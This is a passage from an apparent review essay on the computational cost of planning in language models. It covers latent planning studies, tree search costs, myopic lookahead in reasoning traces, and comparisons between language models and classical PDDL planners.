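This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the effort setting had little effect on these models. On arithmetic they wrote almost exactly as much at high effort as at low effort, so we can't learn much from the experiment about what more reasoning would do. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, with results that favoured "no effect" but did not reach the usual threshold even for moderate evidence. Hu and Wang interpret the setting as an upper limit on the text a model may write, with training determining how much it actually writes on each problem. That may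 be true of these two models on short problems, but the same kind of setting clearly changed the length of the reasoning in the runs that Wani and colleagues studied.

A separate test gives better support for the idea that reasoning length follows difficulty. Hu and Wang compared easier sums with harder ones, such as adding two numbers with adding three, or sums without carrying with sums that need it. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Critics had suggested that reasoning models write long passages even for 2 + 2 because they have learned to be wordy, but a uniform habit wouldn't explain why carrying a digit makes the text longer. A model could still have learned to write more for harder sums without using the extra text the way a person uses extra time.

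Even at a low price per token, hard problems cost more than easy ones. If the same holds for planning, an agent will cost more to run on many of the plans that also take people a long time. However, none of the seven types of problem is a planning task, and people's plans also depend on memory and attention in ways that short reasoning problems may not capture.

### Planning without writing anything

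A model that plans inside the forward pass doesn't need to write reasoning tokens. In the example with 100 billion active parameters, one pass takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, a ten-thousandth of what the written reasoning takes. The model has to run that pass anyway to produce its next token, so planning in it adds almost no computation.

The best-known evidence that language models can plan ahead comes from a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it continued a poem. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before the model wrote its line, though they had guessed that it wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.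 When they altered the "rabbit" activity, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

The change in the earlier words is important because a model might have an internal representation of a word it will write later without using it to prepare for that word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for unwritten planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write earlier text that makes the word fit.

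They tested this on Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it has already selected the next word. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off the internal features representing words such as "accountant" made the models less likely to write "an". Strengthening these features in cases where a model had failed made it succeed much more often.

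This is planning one word ahead. The same models did less well on rhyming couplets. The largest completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. It often had the rhyming sound available from the end of the first line, but it seldom shaped the second line to lead up to a particular word. Instead, the sound became active again near the end of the second line, after the model had written most of it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even their largest model rarely plans several tokens ahead, although the ability grows with size. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) propose simpler tests of this ability that use rhymes and question answering, which could make more models easier to check.

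Rhymes show that a model does some unwritten planning, but they don't measure how many steps it can cover. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures this with a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead from a central point. The model receives a jumbled list of the connections and the point at the end of one path, and it must immediately name the first point on that path. All the paths look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the connections internally. Making the paths one point longer adds one step to the planning.

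The results were poor for such a simple task. A tiny network trained from scratch learned to plan three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning turned off, reached five without examples and seven with examples in the prompt. These figures are generous because a model counted as reaching a depth if it did even slightly, but detectably, better than guessing. Models that were instead trained to write out each step solved twenty-step puzzles, the longest in the study, after only 20 updates to their parameters.

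Larger models could handle many more paths than smaller models, but only slightly longer ones. Seven steps in this puzzle can't be compared directly with the five moves that experts search in four-in-a-row, because following a listed connection is much simpler than judging an opponent's replies.

The limit seems to come mainly from how the models learn. Models trained only on six-step puzzles never did better than guessing, yet some models trained on shorter ones could solve puzzles of up to eight steps. Training rewarded only a correct final answer, so a model had to find the whole method before it received any reward. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps internally because their training included easy puzzles as well as hard ones. Better training could therefore help models plan more steps without writing them down. Xu and colleagues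 also could not train GPT-5.4 on the puzzle, and newer models may do better.

### Paying for planning during training

Training can turn expensive planning into cheap planning. Researchers call this amortisation, after the accounting practice of spreading a large cost over many uses. A model goes through many examples during training, and its parameters change until it can produce a good next step directly. Afterwards, each use costs only a forward pass:

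cost per use = cost of training / number of uses + cost of a forward pass

Suppose training a model to make a certain kind of plan without written reasoning costs $1 million, and the written reasoning would cost 3.6 cents per plan. Ignoring the small cost of the forward pass, the training pays for itself after about 28 million plans. A large provider might reach that number quickly if the plans are common. For a plan that only a few thousand people ever need, paying for the reasoning each time is much cheaper.

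In chess, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network in 2024 on millions of games in which Stockfish, a chess program, had evaluated the possible moves. The network then played at grandmaster level in fast online games against people, without any explicit search through future positions. Choosing each move took little computation, but this depended on the enormous amount of searching Stockfish had already done to produce the training examples, just as the simulated prey's habits came from escapes that another animal had planned.

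Xu and colleagues saw a similar change in their tiny network. They taught it to write out the steps of the path puzzle, then gradually removed the written steps from its training. With two paths to choose from, the network learned to plan six steps internally, compared with three when it had to find a method by itself. The technique didn't fully work on more complicated puzzles, apparently because the network was too small.

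If Hu and Wang are right, models also learn during training how long to think. People decide this each time they plan, whereas a reasoning model seems to have already learned how much text each kind of problem needs. That saves effort on familiar problems, but the model may misjudge how much reasoning an unusual one needs.

Amortised planning is reliable only when a new problem is similar enough to those in training. Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning mechanism in the Qwen-3 models. The models learned to plan ahead to choose "an" before "accountant" and "is" before "1", but rarely to plan a rhyming line. The researchers think this is because learning common tasks reduces a model's training errors more than learning rare ones, and a small model lacks the capacity to learn both. In the path puzzle, a learned method worked on paths a few steps longer than those in training but failed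 on longer ones. Often the model found the right path but named the wrong point on it, which accounted for 95% of the mistakes made by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

An agent with many amortised plans can therefore handle a familiar job, such as fixing a common programming error, with very little computation. When an unfamiliar detail makes the usual fix wrong, the forward pass takes exactly as much computation as before, so the user can't tell from the amount of computation that the plan is now less likely to work.

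## Comparing alternative futures: the cost and use of search

When training has not prepared an agent's model for a problem, the agent may need to search through possible futures before it acts. Search takes far more computation than following one line of thought, and it helps only if the agent examines futures worth considering and uses what it finds to choose an action.

### Two ways to search

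A language model can search within a single reasoning text. An agent rearranging a meeting might write that Tuesday clashes with another booking, that a colleague is away on Wednesday, and that Thursday works. The model controls how many options it considers and when it stops. *Autonomous Tree-search Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) describes this as flattening a tree of possibilities into text, which takes only one call to the model. A survey of agent designs, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 as doing part of the search internally.

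Alternatively, an outside program can run the search. The program stores the tree, prompts the model to propose and score next steps, and selects which to extend. It can ensure that several options are considered and that a bad outcome counts against the step that led to it. But each request is a separate call to the model, so a larger tree requires more computation.

### One round of a search run by a program

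Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested an early version of this approach on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The program first prompts GPT-4 for possible opening steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.

The program then prompts the model to rate whether each set of remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It collects three ratings for each candidate because the ratings vary. The second opening fails because 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24. The program keeps the best five candidates and starts the next round from them. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24.

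When GPT-4 wrote out its steps in a single attempt, it solved 4% of the puzzles, and about 60% of these attempts had failed after the first step. The tree search solved 74%, but 45% when it kept only the best candidate in each round. Proposing good steps mattered more than scoring them well. The search solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them, but 31% when the roles were reversed.

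A fairer comparison gives the simple method more attempts. With 100 attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4 solved 49% of the puzzles at least once. It generated about 6,700 tokens per puzzle, compared with 5,500 for the tree search, which needed about half as many tokens per solved puzzle. But Yao and colleagues report costs of $0.47 per puzzle for the repeated attempts and $0.74 for the tree search, or about a dollar per solved puzzle for both. These costs are hard to reconcile with the token counts, because the tree search also read fewer tokens. By either measure, both methods used many times more than the single attempt.

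Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one path at a time and uses the results so far to choose the next path. *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) describes four stages in each round. In selection, the program follows promising steps from the current situation until it reaches the edge of the tree. In expansion, the model proposes several next steps from there. In simulation, the program plays one of these forward to an end point or a depth limit, choosing whatever looks best at each step. In backpropagation, it passes the result back along the path and updates the value of every step on it.

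Selection has to balance steps that have done well against steps that the program has hardly tried. A common rule picks the step with the highest

value so far + *w* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to the current situation, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the step, and *w* sets how strongly it favours exploring. Suppose *w* is 1 and the program has visited a situation ten times. One step has a value of 0.6 after eight tries, and another has 0.5 after two. Their scores are about 1.14 and 1.57, so the program tries the second step next, even though its value is lower.

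An agent can only search this way if it can go back and try something else. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), which applied Monte Carlo tree search to agents, lists this requirement as a limitation when the agent acts in an environment. An agent can restore an earlier copy of a file but can't unsend an email, so it has to predict the results of actions like sending email instead of trying them.

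### Counting the tokens

Suppose a model proposes five options at every step and the program looks four steps ahead. Exploring every option creates 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 nodes, each representing one possible situation. If the program keeps only the best five nodes at each level, it creates 5 at the first level and 25 at each of the next three, or 80 in all. At 500 tokens per node, this reduces the search from 390,000 tokens to 40,000.

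| Steps ahead | Nodes, exploring everything | Tokens | Nodes, keeping the best five | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 15,000 | 30 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 780 | 390,000 | 80 | 40,000 |
| 8 | 488,280 | 244 million | 180 | 90,000 |

At $3.60 per million tokens, the four-step search costs about $1.40 in full and 14 cents if it keeps only the best five. Looking eight steps ahead would cost nearly $900 in full, but only 32 cents with the best five. So a search can look fairly far ahead for little money if it discards most of its options.

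This count leaves out the calls needed to score each node three times. It also leaves out the input, since the model has to read the task and the path so far on every call. If each of the 80 nodes takes one call that starts with 2,000 tokens of context, the model reads 160,000 tokens, four times as many as it writes.

The user's wait depends on how much of the work runs in parallel. At 100 tokens a second, writing 40,000 tokens in sequence takes 400 seconds. If a provider processes all the nodes at each level in parallel, the user waits only for four levels of 500 tokens, or 20 seconds. In practice, tree search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler prompting, according to *Chain-in-Tree* (2025).

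Measurements in *DynaAct* (2025) show that the extra time can add little accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, one line of reasoning took 1.7 seconds and got 45.4% right. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts took 26.9 seconds and got 52.0% right. RAP, an established tree-search method, was slower than voting at 64.5 seconds and no more accurate at 51.6%. DynaAct, a newer search method that adapts the set of candidate steps as it goes, took 57.6 seconds and got 61.0% right.

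Discarding nodes is also risky because early scores can be wrong. In crosswords, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct but rare word as impossible, so the program abandoned the right path. Without this pruning, the search found solutions to three puzzles it had otherwise missed, but its overall results were worse.

### When search is worth its cost

Zhang and Liu tested whether search helps a model stay within a budget. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, and assigned each action a cost. For example, picking up a block cost 1 and stacking it cost 3, so two six-action plans could cost 14 and 11. These are the costs of carrying out a plan, not of making it. An ordinary program worked out the effect of every action, so the search didn't depend on the model's predictions.

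The table shows the share of puzzles solved with the tightest budget, which allowed only the cheapest possible plan, and with no budget.

| Planner | Tight budget, 6 steps | Tight budget, 12 steps | No budget, 6 steps | No budget, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 2% | 0% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 71% | 6% | 76% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 2% | 0% | 84% | 95% |

Search made a large difference when the plan had to be the cheapest one, at least for short plans. But with no budget, it made GPT-4.1 much worse on the longest plans, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did far better by itself. Zhang and Liu attribute the drop to their program's preference for the cheapest plans. The search may also have run out of rounds before finishing many of the long plans. Zhang and Liu measured efficiency in rounds of search, not tokens, and they acknowledge that making several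 model calls per step is slower than asking the model directly. We therefore can't tell from their results how much computation it took to make a successful plan.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison more directly. It gave a tree search and a set of independent attempts the same allowance of generated tokens and tool calls. Each question required facts from several documents, and a majority vote among the independent attempts determined their answer. With the model GPT-OSS-20B and five tool calls, the tree search answered 33.8% of questions correctly and the independent attempts 19.4%. Even with four times the allowance, the independent attempts reached only 33.4%.

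Most of the gain came from choosing well where to search. At a middle budget of ten tool calls, independent attempts scored 26.8%. Tree search that picked the next node at random scored only 21.5%, because it spread the budget over too many poor paths. Having the model rate each step raised the tree search score to 30.9%. The ratings measured how much the latest step had added, since models tend to be overconfident when they rate their own work as a whole.

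A rule that took account of the remaining budget increased the result further, to 38.8%. It raises each node's value to the power of 1 divided by the fraction of the budget left, then chooses nodes with probability proportional to the resulting numbers. If two nodes have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the program chooses the better one two times in three when the full budget is left. When a quarter is left, the power is 4, and it chooses the better one about 94% of the time. The program therefore explores widely at first and increasingly favors the highest-valued nodes as the budget runs out.

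The test is imperfect evidence of the resources planning requires, because its token allowance covered only what the model wrote, not the context it had to read, and because it tested finding facts, which differs somewhat from planning.

A search also needs to judge steps by where they lead. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions by following links through a network of facts. Some first steps were traps that looked good immediately but led to a poor result. A model choosing one step at a time fell into these traps 55.6% of the time. Keeping several paths but ranking them by how good each step looked raised the figure to 71.9%. Simulating a few steps ahead and using the results to judge the first step reduced it to 17.8%.

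They also prove that, however many paths a program keeps, there is some task in which the best path looks bad at the start and gets discarded. Deeper evaluation helps, but it still needs some pruning to keep the computation manageable. Their full method used about 21,000 tokens, compared with 61,000 for similar accuracy when it didn't restrict the actions it considered. The models they used, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old, and many were not trained to reason at length. In a simulated household, their search succeeded on 77.8% of tasks, almost the same as the 77.4% for a model trained by reinforcement to think before acting, so training can apparently replace some of the search.

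A more recent approach lets the agent direct its own search. In *TreeFlex* (2026), Li, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to save its work at intervals, review short summaries of every saved state, and choose which one to resume. On difficult research questions, a small model trained this way got 48.8% right, compared with 41.5% for one that kept its whole history in a single context. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, another small model solved 54.9%, compared with 43.3% for an agent that condensed its history. Some of these gains may come from keeping failed attempts out of the model's context rather than from search itself.

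Extra search can even make results worse. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, one standard method stopped improving as its token budget grew and then got worse. Changing how the program chose between branches let it keep improving. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, identifies computation and the quality of the scores as the two main obstacles, and recommends searching only when a problem needs it. Similarly, in Chain-in-Tree the program branches only where a check suggests that the next step is uncertain.

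### How far ahead models look in their own reasoning

In all these methods, the outside program makes the search results affect the choice. When a model searches within its own reasoning text, nothing guarantees that the results will affect its choice. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models use the futures they write about.

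The researchers chose four-in-a-row, a game used to study human planning, partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. Twenty-seven models played a tournament in which every pair met four times, for 1,404 games. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the researchers analysed the other 14, which produced 9,696 reasoning texts.

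GPT-5 turned each text into a tree of the moves considered in it, such as two moves for the player and two replies to one of them. The researchers compared GPT-5's trees with those a person had made by hand for 140 texts. The maximum depth matched in 98.6% of cases and the entire tree in 75%. Trees that differed usually did so by a single move.

Models with larger trees tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B also produced larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium effort. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that more search improves play, because only the effort setting changed. But higher effort could also improve other parts of the reasoning, such as reading the board correctly.

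The trees were shallow. The deepest line in a model's tree averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves per turn, depending on the model, and the average across models was 1.78. These figures count both players' moves. An earlier study of people playing the same game fitted a model to their choices and inferred depths of 4 to 6 moves, with greater depth among better players.

The number of first moves a model considered, or its search breadth, predicted how often it won. Depth had no detectable effect once the researchers took breadth into account. But the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from depth, because it had only 14 data points and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply.

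### Whether the deeper moves affect the choice

The researchers next tested several explanations of how the language models chose among the moves in their trees. All of them valued a position by features such as unfinished lines of pieces, but they differed in how they used positions further ahead. A "full-tree" model works back from the end of each sequence of moves, assuming that each player picks the best available move. A "myopic" model uses only the position immediately after each first move.

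Suppose one move leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent has a reply that reduces it to −3. Another move leads to a position worth 3 points, and the opponent's best reply reduces it to 2. The myopic model chooses the first move, and the full-tree model chooses the second.

For all 13 language models with enough usable data, the myopic model predicted choices better than the full-tree model. When the two predicted different moves, the myopic model was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree model on 512. A third model could give deeper positions any weight from zero to full, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every language model. By contrast, the earlier study found that a model with deeper search predicted people's moves better than a myopic one.

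A myopic player still pays attention to the opponent. It can see that three enemy pieces in a row are a threat and block them without imagining further moves. Language models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats, relative to their own, won more often.

The result also held when the researchers replaced their features, which came from work on human players, with a more general set. But three of the new fits gave some weight to deeper positions (0.21 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at high and medium effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking). These models may use some of their lookahead, although the myopic explanation still fitted them better overall.

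To test whether the reasoning affected the choice of move, the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning from three models and had each model choose again using what was left. They always deleted the final paragraphs announcing the decision, so that the model couldn't copy its earlier answer. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move in 0.0% to 2.1% of turns. The table shows the results of deleting more.

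| Also deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about first moves put back | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but with deeper paragraphs put back as well | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed the decision, so the reasoning mattered. But restoring only the paragraphs about first moves brought back most of the original decisions. Restoring the paragraphs about later moves lowered the rate of changed moves by at most 2.1 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

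The deletions show that a model doesn't need to reread its deeper lines to make the same choice, but they don't fully rule out that those lines influenced the verdict when the model first wrote it. A paragraph with the verdict that a move "looks strong" may mention only that first move, even if the model reached the verdict after considering several replies. Such a paragraph would count as shallow and go back into the text. The evidence from the fitted models avoids this problem, and together with the deletions it makes a fairly strong case that deep lookahead had little effect in this game.

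### Why models might ignore their own lookahead

Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. The models' networks may be poor at collecting values scattered through a long text and passing them back to the first move. The models may have learned to choose moves differently, such as by responding to the most obvious threat. Or ignoring distant positions may be sensible, because a model may track the board less accurately with each move it looks ahead. If so, training a model to rely more on its deeper lines could make it play worse unless it also learned to track the board more accurately.

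Chen and colleagues also suggest that people's deliberation stays tied to their decisions because it takes effort, and that language models lack this pressure. A model can therefore keep writing lines that look like expert search while choosing more like a beginner.

This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Hu and Wang's finding that models write more on harder sums also suggests that training teaches them something about how much reasoning a problem needs. One test would be to penalise every token during training and see whether the deeper lines disappear or start to affect the choice. Chen and colleagues propose rewarding models directly for using deep lookahead.

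The user pays for the unused lines either way. In the 140 texts that the researchers transcribed by hand, about 30% of the moves were beyond the first, though those moves may have used a larger or smaller share of the tokens.

### How far the result extends

The two ranges of depth are less directly comparable than they appear, because the researchers read the language models' search from their text but estimated people's search depth by fitting a model to their moves. A language model may also look ahead within a forward pass without writing anything, and that search would not appear in the trees. The people who searched deepest were also experienced players. Collins and colleagues found that people new to a game look only one move ahead at each turn when they simulate it, so the language models may resemble human beginners.

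Four-in-a-row may also favour short-sighted play, because many threats are visible on the board. In a task where an early choice causes trouble only much later, a model might have more reason to use its lookahead, or it might fail more badly. *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, reports a somewhat different result. Of the systems compared, a leading reasoning model came closest to how people behave while learning new games. The two results are compatible, because that study examined how players learn a game rather than how deeply they search.

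The biggest uncertainty is whether the finding applies to current models. All the models in the tournament date from 2025 or earlier, and the analysis excludes those whose providers hide the full reasoning. Newer models may make better use of what they write, especially if they were trained on long tasks in which early mistakes do serious harm to the final result. Outside researchers can repeat the deletion experiment only on models whose complete reasoning they can read and edit.

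## Handing the search to a planning program

The language models in the four-in-a-row tournament wrote about later moves but mostly didn't use them to choose a move. A classical planner does use its search, because the plan it returns is a path the search found. It also takes very little computation to run. But someone first has to describe the problem in a formal language, which can take more work than the search.

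### What goes into a planner and what comes out

Most classical planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL description has two parts. The first defines a domain, a family of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions, such as delivering packages by truck. The second defines a single task in that domain by listing its objects, starting state and goal.

Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, a route joins Paris to London, and the goal is to get the package to London. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the planner can use it, and effects, which change the state.

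| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | truck and package in the same city | package in truck | package in that city |
| Drive | truck in one city, route to another | truck in the second city | truck in the first city |
| Unload | package in truck, truck in a city | package in that city | package in truck |

From the starting state, the truck could load the package or leave without it. The planner works out the state that each action would produce, then the states that could follow from those, until it reaches a state where the package is in London. It returns three actions: load in Paris, drive to London, unload in London. The names don't affect the search, so if "drive" became "xqz" throughout the description, the planner would return the same plan.

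Even slightly larger tasks need some guidance. With ten packages and three cities, there are 3 × 4^10 states, or about 3.1 million, because each package can be in any of the cities or in the truck, and the truck can be in any city. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how much work remains. For deliveries, it could count two actions for each package waiting in the wrong city and one for each package in the truck. Loading the package in Paris lowers this estimate from 2 to 1, while driving away empty leaves it at 2. A best-first search would therefore load the package first.

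### Language models and planners on the same tasks

Language models used to do badly at such problems. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that the models could not reliably solve even small planning tasks. Success fell close to zero when the actions were renamed, which suggested that the models were recalling familiar solutions. In 2024, Kambhampati and others argued that language models can't plan but can help other programs plan.

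Newer models do much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. (The paper's current version includes models from 2026.) Each model received the PDDL files and examples from two other domains, and had one attempt per task without tools. The planners had up to 30 minutes per task. The program VAL checked every plan. In a second round, the researchers replaced all the names in the descriptions with random strings.

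| | Solved, original names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is small and depends on the mix of domains. It solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 31 for the best planner. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34.

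The scrambled names hurt GPT-5 much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's reasoning text showed that it often recognised the disguised problem in four of the eight domains, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training. But it lost seven tasks overall in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognition probably explains little of its success.

Each planner used one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and typically solved tasks within seconds. The language models need clusters of GPUs, and DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even when they solved as many tasks.

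The planner also costs much less. On the scrambled tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, which would cost nearly $2 at $30 per million. If a processor core costs 5 cents an hour, running a planner for the full half-hour costs 2.5 cents. Two dollars is still very little for a plan with hundreds of steps, but a company that plans thousands of deliveries would save a lot by using the planner. A planner also never returns an invalid plan, whereas somebody has to check a language model's plans.

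### Simulating one action at a time

An agent can also use a program that simulates actions while the model chooses them. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 Blocksworld puzzles with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The model chose one action at a time, received the new state after each, and could start again if the attempt seemed to be failing. Every method had three minutes per puzzle.

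Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved 85.3% of the puzzles. Haiku solved 63.7% when it wrote whole plans and tried again after each invalid one, and 66.7% with the simulator. The simulator also raised the number of tokens per solved puzzle from about 45,000 to 255,000.

The simulator confirmed that each action was allowed but didn't show whether it had brought the goal closer. The model gave up on six puzzles as unsolvable, although it had solved four of them by writing whole plans. Göbel and colleagues contrast the simulator's feedback with that in programming, where a failed test shows an agent that something is wrong and often where. They suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, which a planner's heuristic already provides.

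On the puzzles that every method solved, Haiku's plans were usually shorter than the planner's, even when the planner spent its remaining time improving them. In one group of puzzles, Haiku's plans averaged about 60 actions, while the planner's first plans averaged 164. A shorter plan may be worth the extra tokens if each action takes a lot of time or money to carry out. However, Blocksworld is so widely documented that Haiku may have remembered good solutions, and the researchers ran each puzzle only once.

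### Writing the search once

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) argued against calling a language model at every step of a search, since the model can write code for those steps once. They had GPT-4 write two short functions, a successor function that lists every state that can follow from a given state and a goal test that checks whether a state meets the goal. An ordinary search program then used these functions to look for a solution.

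In the Game of 24, the successor function combines two of the numbers and returns the shorter list. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows up to six results, because order matters in subtraction and division. So there are at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps after each, and six last steps after each of those. Including the start, there are at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states, few enough for a program to try them all.

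GPT-4 produced correct functions in an average of 2.2 calls. The program then took two to seven seconds on an ordinary computer to solve all 1,361 solvable puzzles in the set and show that the one remaining puzzle had no solution. Yao and colleagues reported that their tree search cost $0.74 per puzzle, which would come to about $1,000 for the same set.

Katz and colleagues made a similar estimate for 502 small Blocksworld puzzles. Calling GPT-4 for every state would have taken about 14 days and cost more than $1,000 at the prices of the time, while the generated code took less than ten seconds.

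These savings depend on the code being correct. In the experiments, a person read it and told the model about any mistakes. *Automating Thought of Search* (2024) replaced that person with automatic tests and still reached 100% accuracy in every domain it covered. Trying every state is practical only for small problems. A Blocksworld puzzle has 125 states with four blocks and 866 with five, while the competition tasks have hundreds of blocks.

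For larger problems, the model can also write a heuristic. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked each model for 25 heuristics per domain, tried them on practice tasks and kept the best. The one they kept from DeepSeek-R1 for Blocksworld adds two actions for each block in the wrong place and two more for every block on top of it.

With R1's heuristics, a simple planner written in Python solved 373 of 720 new tasks. The same planner solved 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic, and a much faster planner solved 324 with the best general-purpose one. But in a domain where robots paint floor tiles, the Python planner solved four tasks with R1's heuristics and ten with the standard one.

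All the model calls for these experiments cost about $7. R1's 25 heuristics for one domain cost about 77 cents, or less than a cent for each of the 90 test tasks, and using them on more tasks would take no more tokens. When R1 wrote whole plans itself in the later comparison, it solved 44% of the tasks in the same eight domains, compared with 52% for its heuristics. The tasks differed but were similar in size, so having R1 write heuristics, the cheaper method, seems to have worked at least as well.

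Finding the shortest plan requires a stricter heuristic that never overestimates the work remaining. If an estimate is too high, the search may pass over the start of the best plan. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write such heuristics with proofs, and a separate program checked the proofs.

A proof must show that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action costs. Then, if 12 actions costing one point each lead from some state to the goal, the estimate for that state is at most 12. The delivery heuristic described earlier meets both conditions, since loading or unloading a package lowers the estimate by at most one and driving doesn't change it.

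With these heuristics, the planner found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner for such problems. It still left more than two-thirds of the tasks unsolved. The model developed a heuristic and its proof once per domain, so new tasks in that domain needed no more model calls.

### When the description is wrong or impossible to write

In an ordinary search for any valid plan, a bad heuristic can waste time but can't make the result invalid. A plan based on a bad description, however, can look valid and fail in practice. VAL can't detect this, because it checks the plan against the same description.

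Even experts make such mistakes. While testing their system, Pereira and colleagues found an error in a practice task from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The description listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could move onto the same tile.

Language models also have trouble writing descriptions. Saraiva and Kirste (2026) call generating a full description in one go brittle, so they have the model build it step by step with tool calls. Repairing a faulty description adds to the cost. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), the cost grows in proportion to the number of repair rounds when a leading model directs every repair.

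Some problems don't fit this kind of description. Classical planning assumes that the starting state is fully known and that every action has one known result. But a conference organiser doesn't know whether an invited speaker will accept. If the description gives "speaker confirmed" as the effect of "send invitation", the plan will make no allowance for a refusal.

Using a programming language instead of PDDL somewhat widens the range of problems a planning program can handle. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) used Rust to describe problems that are difficult to express in PDDL. But the code still has to specify what each action does, so it wouldn't help the organiser predict the speaker's answer.

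The goal may also be too vague for a planner. A planner can look for a timetable in which nobody speaks in two rooms at once, but it can't look for "a good conference" until somebody decides what would make it good. A language model can suggest conditions, but choosing among them may take most of the effort. An agent also has to judge whether a problem suits a planner. *LLM+P* (2023), an early system in which a language model translated problems for a planner, left that judgement to its users.

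### Whether this gives AI an advantage

A person and an agent who give a planning program the same description can get the same plan with the same amount of computation. Any advantage for the agent comes from writing the description and the heuristic, which human experts have usually done by hand.

Suppose an expert paid $60 an hour takes eight hours to describe a delivery problem, at a cost of $480. If a language model writes the description for $20 and the expert spends two hours checking it, the cost falls to $140. That saves $340, which is 34 cents a plan if a company uses the description for 1,000 plans. If it needs only one plan, it saves the full $340 on that plan. The saving per plan is therefore greatest for one-off problems, which people would seldom bother to describe formally. These figures are only an illustration, as none of these studies timed people doing the same work.

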